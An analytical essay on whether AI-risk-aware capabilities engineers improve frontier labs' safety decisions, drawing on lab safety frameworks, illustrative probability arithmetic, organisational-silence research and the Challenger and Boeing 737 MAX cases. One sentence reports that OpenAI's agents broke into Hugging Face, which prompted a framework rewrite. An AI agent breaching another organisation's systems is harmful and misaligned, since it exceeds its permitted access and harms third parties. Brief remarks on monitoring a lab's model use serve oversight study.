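# Whether risk-aware capabilities staff make frontier AI labs' decisions safer

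## The claim and who makes decisions at a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Some of the people who build these models are risk-aware, meaning they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and treat that as a reason to act differently at work. A common defence of their working at a frontier lab is that a lab with such engineers makes safer decisions than one without them. This is a causal claim, and past decisions can provide evidence for or against it.

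In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of answers from people the careers nonprofit thought well informed, one contributor writes that risk-aware capabilities staff "can help build the political will in those organizations to address safety issues", and another calls employees part of an organisation's "conscience". 80,000 Hours itself suggested in 2023 that such staff might "help guide internal culture in a more risk-sensitive direction". Curi (2026) went further in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reporting for Axios that a few elite researchers were challenging executives and shaping policy, and had nearly as much say over the terms of the public debate as Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

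The claim that risk-aware capabilities staff make a lab's decisions safer combines three claims. First, these staff may shift the lab's culture, so that colleagues come to see some test or precaution as normal and carry it out without an order. Second, they may raise objections, telling someone with authority that a particular plan is dangerous. The economist Albert Hirschman called this voice. Third, they may check leaders, who hold back from a plan because staff could refuse to work on it, leave, or speak in public. Hirschman called leaving, or threatening to leave, exit. Staff's leverage is the damage they could do to the lab by refusing, leaving or speaking out.

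Each claim can be true without the others. Staff could have plenty of voice but no leverage if executives listen to their objections and proceed anyway. An executive might also drop a plan because he expects a walkout, in which case staff have leverage even though nobody has objected. Culture is the hardest to observe, because a precaution that everybody takes for granted leaves no record of a dispute.

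### Capabilities staff and safety staff

Capabilities staff work mainly on making models more able or getting them into products, while safety staff work mainly on finding, measuring or reducing the harm that models could do. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024), by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists roles aimed at reducing risk, including alignment research (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside models), release policy, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Work on larger models, better architectures, better optimisers and better hardware is capabilities work.

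The line between capabilities and safety work is blurry in places. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, is widely regarded as an alignment technique. 80,000 Hours notes that it has arguably sped up the whole field too. Team structures also change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A person's main work is a better test than their team's name or their opinions, so an engineer who runs pretraining counts as capabilities staff even if they worry about human extinction.

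The claim concerns capabilities staff because they rely on it most to justify their jobs. A safety researcher can justify the job by the research, even if no executive ever listens. But 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed up the development of the systems it worries about. A risk-aware capabilities engineer therefore needs some other benefit to outweigh the work's likely harm, and the benefit at issue here is influence over the lab's decisions.

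Capabilities staff may also have more leverage. Curi describes the best machine-learning researchers as extraordinarily scarce, with pay packages that have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab can't train its next model without the people who run its training clusters, but it can do so without its interpretability team, at least for a while.

Most of the famous dissenters, however, were safety staff, including the OpenAI employees who resigned in spring 2024. Their cases show how leaders respond to objections from people whose job is to raise them. Leaders might take a pretraining lead's objection more seriously because she is harder to replace, or less seriously because risk is not her field. Evidence about safety staff is therefore only indirect evidence about the claim.

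### How a lab makes a model

Pretraining comes first. Engineers train a very large neural network on a huge body of text and other data, adjusting it step by step until it predicts well what comes next. The initial choices of data, model size and hardware determine most of the cost.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software or solving a mathematics problem, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers build the tasks, the graders and the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where the attempts run. In 2024, 80,000 Hours still rated work after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, as less likely to hasten transformative AI. By September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning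 run continues, which is hard to reconcile with treating that stage as minor.

Testers evaluate the model during and after training. They measure what it can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether the safeguards hold. The lab then releases the model in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next.

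Most choices within each stage never reach an executive. An engineer decides which web pages a filter drops, or what score an attempt gets if the model cheated. A team lead decides which experiments get computing time and which bugs justify delaying a run. The labs have written rules for decisions above that level.

### Safety frameworks and who has the last word

A safety framework is a lab's published policy tying what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces one statement of the basic rule, that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs to. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model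 with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

These promises have exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must find that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

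Anthropic has loosened the conditional further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close.

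OpenAI's April 2025 procedure begins with automated tests on every model the framework covers. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, more evaluation, or stronger safeguards, but it cannot block a decision or, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

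Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In November OpenAI still gave the advisory group and the board committee their roles, but it described those roles more loosely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

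Anthropic's procedure ends similarly. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on deployment and development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can say in a Risk Report that the industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review.

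Boards can also dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's did with Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when the company later restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions.

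The two labs' procedures give capabilities staff information and a channel for complaints, but no vote. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic sends unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and accepts anonymous reports that the company has broken its own policy. An engineer who can show that the lab is about to break a written rule has a stronger case than one who only disagrees with a judgement.

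### Three kinds of decision

Staff have very different amounts of power over different decisions, and a win on one kind is poor evidence about another.

- Technical defaults are the settings and habits of everyday engineering: what a grader rewards, what a sandbox can reach, how much a monitor records. Engineers and team leads make most of these choices themselves. The expensive ones move upwards. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, and no engineer commits that much alone.
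- Release and training decisions are about whether to start, continue or pause a training run, and whether, when and with what safeguards to release a model. The chief executive decides, on advice. OpenAI's choice to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 belongs here.
- Company strategy covers money, lobbying, military contracts and the overall pace of development. The chief executive and other senior executives decide, sometimes with the board.

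Safety frameworks deal mainly with release and training. They cover little of strategy (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy) and leave most technical defaults to the people who set them. Nearly all the victories Curi reports from autumn 2026 concern strategy, especially lobbying, where staff have no formal role.

### What "safer" means, and compared with what

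A decision is safer than the alternative if it makes severe harm less likely or reduces the harm when something goes wrong. The labs define severe harm differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic has in mind existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which a precaution against harm on OpenAI's scale may do nothing to prevent.

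Nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, so the evidence for safer decisions has to be indirect, such as testers running an evaluation that the schedule had left out, engineers adding a safeguard, or the lab giving fewer people access to a dangerous feature. Delays are harder to judge. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but it is plausible. Delaying a release by six weeks to repair a known fault is a safer decision, but merely releasing the same model six weeks later may not be.

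Even a clearly safer decision does not show that staff caused it, since leaders also respond to regulators, investors, rivals, the press and their own models' misbehaviour, often in the same week. Showing that staff made the difference requires knowing what the lab would have decided if they had been absent or had kept quiet. Most public episodes are, at best, evidence about what happens when staff speak up instead of keeping quiet. Advice to take a capabilities job depends on a harder comparison, between the worried engineer and whoever the lab would have hired instead, who might also have objected.

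Some evidence from OpenAI fits the claim that staff check leaders. In autumn 2026 Greg Brockman, the company's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped to push the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

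But the same article contains a rival explanation. Political backlash against AI had grown, safety incidents had drawn scrutiny, and executives had begun trying to shape regulation because they now saw some of it as inevitable. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed internal debate and attributed the company's policy positions to what it was seeing in its technology. Brockman would be expected to keep his money under either explanation.

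To credit the researchers, we would want some evidence that he still meant to donate after the backlash began and changed his mind when they objected. Curi reports none, and does not sort the critics into capabilities and safety staff. Staff pressure probably helped, but we don't know how much. Even then, cancelling a donation leads to a safer model only if it changes an election or a bill and the resulting law changes what a lab does.

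## How one employee's concern could change a decision

Suppose an engineer who works on reinforcement learning comes to think that her lab's next training run is dangerous. Her worry makes the lab safer only if five things happen:

1. She learns of the risk while the lab can still act on it.
2. She tells someone.
3. Her objection reaches a person with the authority to decide.
4. That person changes the decision.
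5. The change lasts.

Each step has some probability of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, and her chance of success is the product of these five probabilities. That chance can be very small even if no single step looks hopeless. Most arguments about whether worried people should take capabilities jobs are about one or two of these steps.

### What makes each step more or less likely

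Whether an employee learns of a risk depends on her team and on how much the lab tells its staff. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagined a careless lab with only a handful of worried employees. One commenter replied that labs reportedly already restrict the sharing of some information between teams, and that automation might let a tiny trusted group build the most powerful systems without telling anyone else. Another thought that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, even if nobody deliberately withholds it.

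She may also know the facts but no longer think them worth mentioning. 80,000 Hours put its question about capabilities jobs to 22 people, and one of the eleven who answered warned of "value drift". This contributor could easily imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind, befriending AI researchers, and deciding that the risk was overblown without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Another had noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity explained much of this. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, tells newcomers to expect their views to move towards the median of what they read and hear. It adds that this could be an improvement if their colleagues are right. Outsiders would find it hard to tell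 whether an engineer changed her mind because she learned something or because she adopted her colleagues' views.

Money and secrecy also discourage employees from speaking up. An employee with unsold equity loses money if her objection hurts the company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed the company's papers and blog posts, and that this shaped which projects people would take on. The review doesn't stop anyone from objecting internally, but a researcher who avoids an awkward topic never produces the evidence that an internal objection would need.

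Rank matters most at the third step. An engineer talks to her team lead every day, but several managers may stand between her and the chief executive, and any of them can soften her objection or drop it. The researcher who was about to join a safety team thought an employee might shift a team's views but would find it much harder to shift the whole organisation's. For this reason, one 80,000 Hours contributor favoured very senior roles and opposed junior ones for people who planned to lobby for work on AI risk from a capabilities job.

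At the fourth step, the evidence, the standing of the person presenting it, and the time or money the change would take all matter. Correcting a grader might take a few days, but delaying a release could cost a great deal of revenue, so leaders will demand a stronger case for a delay. Another contributor advised employees to spend at least 95% of their working time doing their job well, because criticism "is far more powerful coming from a high performer". That leaves at most about two hours a week for everything else, including building the case.

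Finally, leaders may reverse a decision when a rival releases a better model, or after the person who pressed for it leaves. Shlegeris expects companies to roll back precautions that make other people's work harder. A check built into the training software will probably last longer than a promise made in a meeting.

### The arithmetic of many worried employees

Nobody has measured these probabilities at a frontier lab, though researchers have studied objections in other industries. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Give the engineer a 0.5 chance of learning of the risk in time, 0.5 of speaking, 0.4 of reaching someone who decides, 0.1 of changing the decision, and 0.5 that the change lasts:

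0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

Her concern has a 1 in 200 chance of changing the decision. Making the fourth step certain would multiply that chance by ten, while making any other step certain would multiply it by 2.5 at most.

If the lab employs fifty such people and each one's success is independent of the others', the chance that all fifty fail is 0.995^50, or about 78%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 22%.

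Independence is a bad assumption for the largest decisions. If all fifty employees object to the same release, they all have to persuade the same chief executive, and the fiftieth engineer with the same argument tells him little that the first did not. The last two steps, in which he changes the decision and keeps to it, therefore succeed or fail once for everybody, with a combined probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With fifty worried employees, at least one will almost certainly reach him, but the overall chance cannot exceed 5% however many speak.

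| Worried employees | Chance of success if each case is independent | Chance of success if one leader decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 22% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 63% | 5.0% |

With a single leader, the fiftieth employee raises the chance of changing the decision by about 1 in 35,000. The maximum chance, however many employees there are, falls further, to 2.5%, if the lab also either tells all of them about a project or hides it from all of them.

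The independent case fits technical defaults better, since many engineers and team leads set them separately. Fifty worried engineers could improve many graders and sandboxes while having almost no effect on whether the lab releases the model.

Anyone using this calculation to choose a career would have to subtract what a replacement would have achieved. If the replacement were half as likely to speak up but otherwise the same, the worried engineer would add only 0.0025. Even that could be well worth it if the decision might kill millions of people. But the argument then depends on a probability that nobody knows, and the harm from her ordinary work is just as uncertain.

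### Acting together

Fifty people who threaten to leave together give a leader a reason to change his mind that fifty separate objections do not. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could credibly leave. When people leave without complaining (exit), the organisation suffers, but managers may never find out what was wrong. Managers do find out when people complain (voice), but they can ignore the complaint. Attachment to the organisation (loyalty) keeps people from leaving at once and gives them a reason to try complaining first, but if they are so loyal that they would never leave, they have no credible threat to back their complaints.

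A threat to resign is more likely to change a decision when many researchers make it. Suppose that delaying a release would cost the lab $300 million, that losing one senior researcher would cost $20 million, and that the chief executive thinks anyone who threatens to resign has a 50% chance of doing it. He ignores a single threat because its expected cost is only $10 million. The expected cost of thirty threats equals the cost of the delay, and any more would make delaying cheaper, even if he thinks the researchers are wrong about the risk.

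In the five-step chain, the threat raises the fourth number. If that number rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the ceiling on a release decision rises from 5% to 20%, which separate objections could not achieve, however many there were. The fifth number may not rise at all, since a leader who gave in only because of the threat could return to the original plan once the group has lost interest or broken up.

Organising a threat to stop work or quit is difficult. Staff have to find out who agrees with them, which is harder if the lab keeps teams apart. They then have to agree on a demand more specific than "slow down", such as "do not start this run until the sandbox has been repaired". They also need to be able to afford to leave. One 80,000 Hours contributor urged lab employees to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make changing jobs too hard. Equity that employees receive over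 several years makes leaving harder.

OpenAI's staff overcame these obstacles within days in November 2023. But they wanted their chief executive back, and most people find it easier to defend a boss and a share price than to delay a product. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argue that people who joined labs to make AI safer but would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) should say so publicly. Their colleagues would then also learn who agrees with them, which employees need to know before they can make a threat as a group.

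### What capabilities staff have in their favour

One argument for worried people taking capabilities jobs is that they may have more chances to point out risks, since safety staff may not know about everything the lab is developing. A commenter made this argument in reply to Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), which opposes even safety jobs at the labs. The argument concerns the first step, noticing a risk, and it is probably right about early warning signs in training. Its strength depends on how the lab divides up its work. An engineer who optimises one part of the pretraining software may know less about a model's dangerous abilities than a safety tester who has spent a month trying to bring them out.

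The same commenter thought that colleagues can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" who talks about extinction, but would find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer who builds the models. That would help at the third and fourth steps. Hirschman described how American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government came to be treated as the house dissenters. Their colleagues could predict what they would say, which made it easy to discount. Safety staff run this risk because of their job titles. A capabilities engineer starts without the label but will earn it if she objects to every release, so she will have more influence if she objects rarely and is right when she does.

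The third advantage is that skilled staff are scarce, which strengthens the threat to leave at the fourth step. But that scarcity also undermines a common excuse for taking the job, that one worried person adds little to progress in AI. One 80,000 Hours contributor made this argument by comparing one extra researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. Another replied, in effect, that the field is small and its talent extremely concentrated, with individual top researchers and engineers responsible for a good deal of the total progress.

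Both arguments may be right about different people, but the same person can't rely on both. If a lab could easily replace an engineer, her work does little extra harm, but her resignation is no threat. If the lab could not replace her, she has leverage, but she is also speeding up its work considerably. The exception would be someone whose departure would hurt the lab for reasons unrelated to her output, for example because forty colleagues would follow her.

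### What they lack

Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, describes ten employees who worry about misalignment (models pursuing aims that people did not intend) at a company that says it cares about the problem but does little about it. They have little political capital and depend on their leaders' goodwill. All they can do is make it easier for the company to let them continue their work than to fire them, so their precautions have to use few resources and create almost no work for anyone else. He sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power.

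These employees avoid the third and fourth steps by taking precautions that nobody will bother to stop. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially if they were very thoughtful, and writes that "Ten is much better than zero". A commenter with experience at Google objected that almost every useful precaution disrupts other people's work, and guessed that the group would get about 0.3% of the computing power. The commenter accepted that the group could probably monitor the lab's own use of its models by checking the records afterwards, and could do useful work with the smaller share of computing power. The two therefore disagree about how much the group could achieve. Both are discussing people who work on safety measures full time, whereas a capabilities engineer has another job to do.

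Ellen takes a harsher view of depending on leaders. Under competitive pressure, managers can tell staff to do research they never signed up for, and then "You can abide, or get fired." This bears on the second step, where fear keeps people quiet, and on the last, where managers undo an employee's gains by moving her elsewhere. It applies less to an engineer whom other companies would hire within a week, because she would lose some equity and her access, but not her career.

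An engineer's lack of authority hardly matters for the settings she controls herself, but it is a more serious problem for release decisions and company strategy. Some defenders of these jobs reply that worried people will be promoted. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' collection thought that much of the benefit of safety researchers came from their influence on norms and organisations, and wanted people with the same concerns in important roles throughout the field. Another pointed out that faster progress leaves less time to "climb the ladder". A capabilities engineer who plans to wait for seniority contributes to that faster progress, so her own work reduces the time she has to be promoted.

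Ellen's remaining objection, which falls outside the five steps, is that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, whether or not any decision changes. Ellen was writing about safety researchers, but an engineer whose friends know she fears extinction also lends the company some credibility. Another contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection added that joining a lab weakens the message conscientious people would send by refusing capabilities work.

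The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took this worry seriously when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He published a long essay partly to explain how far he endorsed the company, and he negotiated the freedom to keep writing about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. Few engineers will publish such an essay or negotiate such terms. The commenter who defended capabilities jobs replied that someone else would make the lab look reassuring anyway, only slightly less well. That is plausible for an unknown engineer, but much less so for a famous one.

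80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed with him, and that lab jobs, including some outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. But in its review of these jobs, it advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take one. It treats such influence as a possible bonus for people who expect to do good in other ways. The arithmetic supports this advice, which 80,000 Hours gives even though it lists lab jobs.

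Some sceptics still want a few worried people inside the labs. Joe Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. In a forum comment, he favoured having at least a few competent, safety-conscious people at the major labs, so that outsiders keep some access if secrecy grows. He thought the main benefit would be a single well-placed whistleblower who could warn the public of an obvious and immediate threat.

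Whistleblowing puts the public and regulators in place of the lab's leaders at the third and fourth steps, so one stubborn chief executive no longer sets the ceiling. The first step becomes harder because the whistleblower needs to have seen the crucial evidence, which labs may show only to a few senior people. She can probably blow the whistle only once. If she waits for unmistakable proof, she may be too late, but if she goes early, the public may not see why she was alarmed.

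### When the most worried people leave

If the most worried employees leave an AI lab, the remaining staff are less worried on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. People who write about AI labs call this "evaporative cooling", because evaporating water cools as its fastest molecules escape.

In an imaginary team of ten, two members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, three at 20% and five at 2%, so the average is 17%. If the two at 50% resign, the average of the remaining eight drops to just under 9%. The three who said 20% then hold the most extreme opinion on the team and have fewer allies to discuss it with. They may keep quiet, adopt the majority's view, or resign as well.

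Hirschman noticed the same problem decades earlier, observing that the people who care most about quality are often the ones who would complain most effectively and the first to leave when quality falls. Their departure lowers the chance that anyone speaks up, makes a joint threat harder to organise, and means they can no longer threaten to leave. Leaving may still be the right choice if it alerts outsiders or if their work would do more good elsewhere, and a threat to leave loses its force if nobody ever carries it out.

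A successful protest could also make later ones less likely by changing whom companies hire. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay feared that companies would conclude that people who worry about misalignment are always causing trouble, and stop employing them.

Shlegeris usually advises worried safety researchers not to leave a company that has very few of them, though his advice depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where he thinks many people would try to put reasonable precautions in place, so one more would add much less. Rogero also doubted the value of sending another researcher there. Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic might already be taking too much of the safety community's talent, but joined anyway because the particular job suited him.

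By the illustrative numbers, worried employees do more good if they are spread across labs. If an engineer moves from a lab with fifty worried employees to a lab with none, the chance of a safer release decision rises by half a percentage point at the new lab and barely falls at the old one. But she would have no allies at the new lab, her own views would be more likely to drift, and she would have more reason to quit.

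## What other industries show about employees who object

Employees in ordinary companies often keep quiet about problems they think are important. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Roughly another quarter would speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, usually their own tasks and not the wider organisation. If AI engineers are similar, they will more readily report a faulty grader than question a decision to release a model.

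The 85% figure includes every interviewee who had stayed silent even once, so it is not the chance that an employee stays silent about any particular danger. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up at work, and most of their concerns were about incompetent colleagues, bad processes or pay. Their reasons for staying silent are more useful than the figure, and many gave several.

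| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships at work | 27.5% |
| Speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

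More people mentioned labels and damaged relationships than punishment. Milliken and colleagues speculate that a label harms an employee gradually, as coworkers who see the employee as a troublemaker start to hear questions as attacks and offer less information and help, until the employee can no longer do the job well.

Twenty-six of the 34 also said that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. A lab could therefore employ dozens of worried engineers without any of them raising their concerns.

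People can also keep quiet without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then survey data to study beliefs about speaking to superiors that employees take for granted. A reader's summary of the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), names five such beliefs, which amount to the following:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism personally.
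- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that speaking can seem risky simply because it seems "wrong or out of place". The belief that employees need solid data before they speak up matters most for AI risk. An engineer who worries about a catastrophe that has never happened will rarely have solid data, so she may wait for evidence that arrives too late.

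Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, they found that feeling powerless also plays a key part in employees' silence. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* adds that powerlessness matters much less when employees think their supervisor is open to input. Senior capabilities staff know how much the lab needs them, so they should find it easier to speak up than most employees.

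All three projects concern whether people speak up, but a company can hear an objection and still ignore it. Some of the most detailed records of how managers respond to objections come from investigations of disasters. These records can show how an objection fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often objections fail, because there is no public inquiry when managers sensibly postpone a launch.

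### The Challenger launch decision

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol learned that the temperature at the space shuttle's launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to contain hot gas. Cold rubber is harder and seals more slowly. These engineers worked on the boosters, so their position was closer to that of capabilities staff than safety staff.

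The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed what followed:

1. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol raised its concerns by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. One Marshall manager heard a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed an answer, and decided not to tell the officials above him.
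2. At 8:45 p.m. a larger conference began. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that the worst leak past an O-ring had occurred on a launch at 53°F (12°C). Someone replied that a launch at 75°F had leaked too. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.
3. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. The head of Thiokol's booster programme supported him.
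4. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data. By his own account, he may also have complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might keep the shuttle grounded until April.
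5. At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four executives then made the decision without the engineers.
6. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody on the line spoke.

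Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. The NASA managers told him it was not his concern. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The shuttle exploded the next morning, 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

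The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. Officials have a motive to say this after a fatal accident, but the Commission also thought it highly unlikely that the people who made the final decision would have launched if they had known all the facts.

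The engineers' advice prevailed for about two hours. Their own vice-president had adopted it, and Hardy's promise gave Thiokol something close to a veto. The engineers then lost because the burden of proof had shifted. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers had evidence of danger but could not prove that the seals would fail.

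### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had both spent years learning to accept damage to the O-rings. They would find damage that the design did not allow for, analyse it, and conclude that the risk was acceptable. When the shuttle came back safely, that amount of damage came to seem normal, and slightly worse damage on a later flight no longer looked alarming. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and she disputed the reading of the disaster as a story about brave engineers and bad managers.

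Much of the evidence that the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident collected fits her account. After a 1985 flight damaged a backup seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office received no anomaly report about it. Boisjoly's own chart included the reasons for continuing to fly, and he testified that one test result had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. Mulloy defended the launch by repeating a rationale from 1982.

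A more stubborn engineer or a direct line to the launch director might have saved the Challenger crew if the managers were simply reckless. But if Vaughan is right, the engineers' case was already weak by the night before the launch, partly because they had helped establish the view that damaged seals were tolerable. The two explanations are compatible, since Marshall's managers did keep the dispute from their superiors. Vaughan's gives more reason to doubt that worried engineers improve a lab's culture, because they may come to accept new risks along with everyone else.

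### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. AirInsight (2020) reported that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing had either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or dealt with them inadequately. The committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which its Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment"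 among the five main factors from the investigation.

The committee described in detail one objection, by Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX. He too worked on making the product. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the factory's most senior official, to warn that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established processes. Pierson counted 38 unfinished aircraft outside the factory and recommended stopping the production line until staff had caught up.

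Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule. It took Pierson more than five weeks and another email to get a meeting. Pierson said at the meeting that the military would stop an operation in such a state, and by his account Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production. Pierson retired early in August, and the first crash came in October. Undue pressure was not a new subject at Boeing, as the committee's report also covers a 2016 survey about it.

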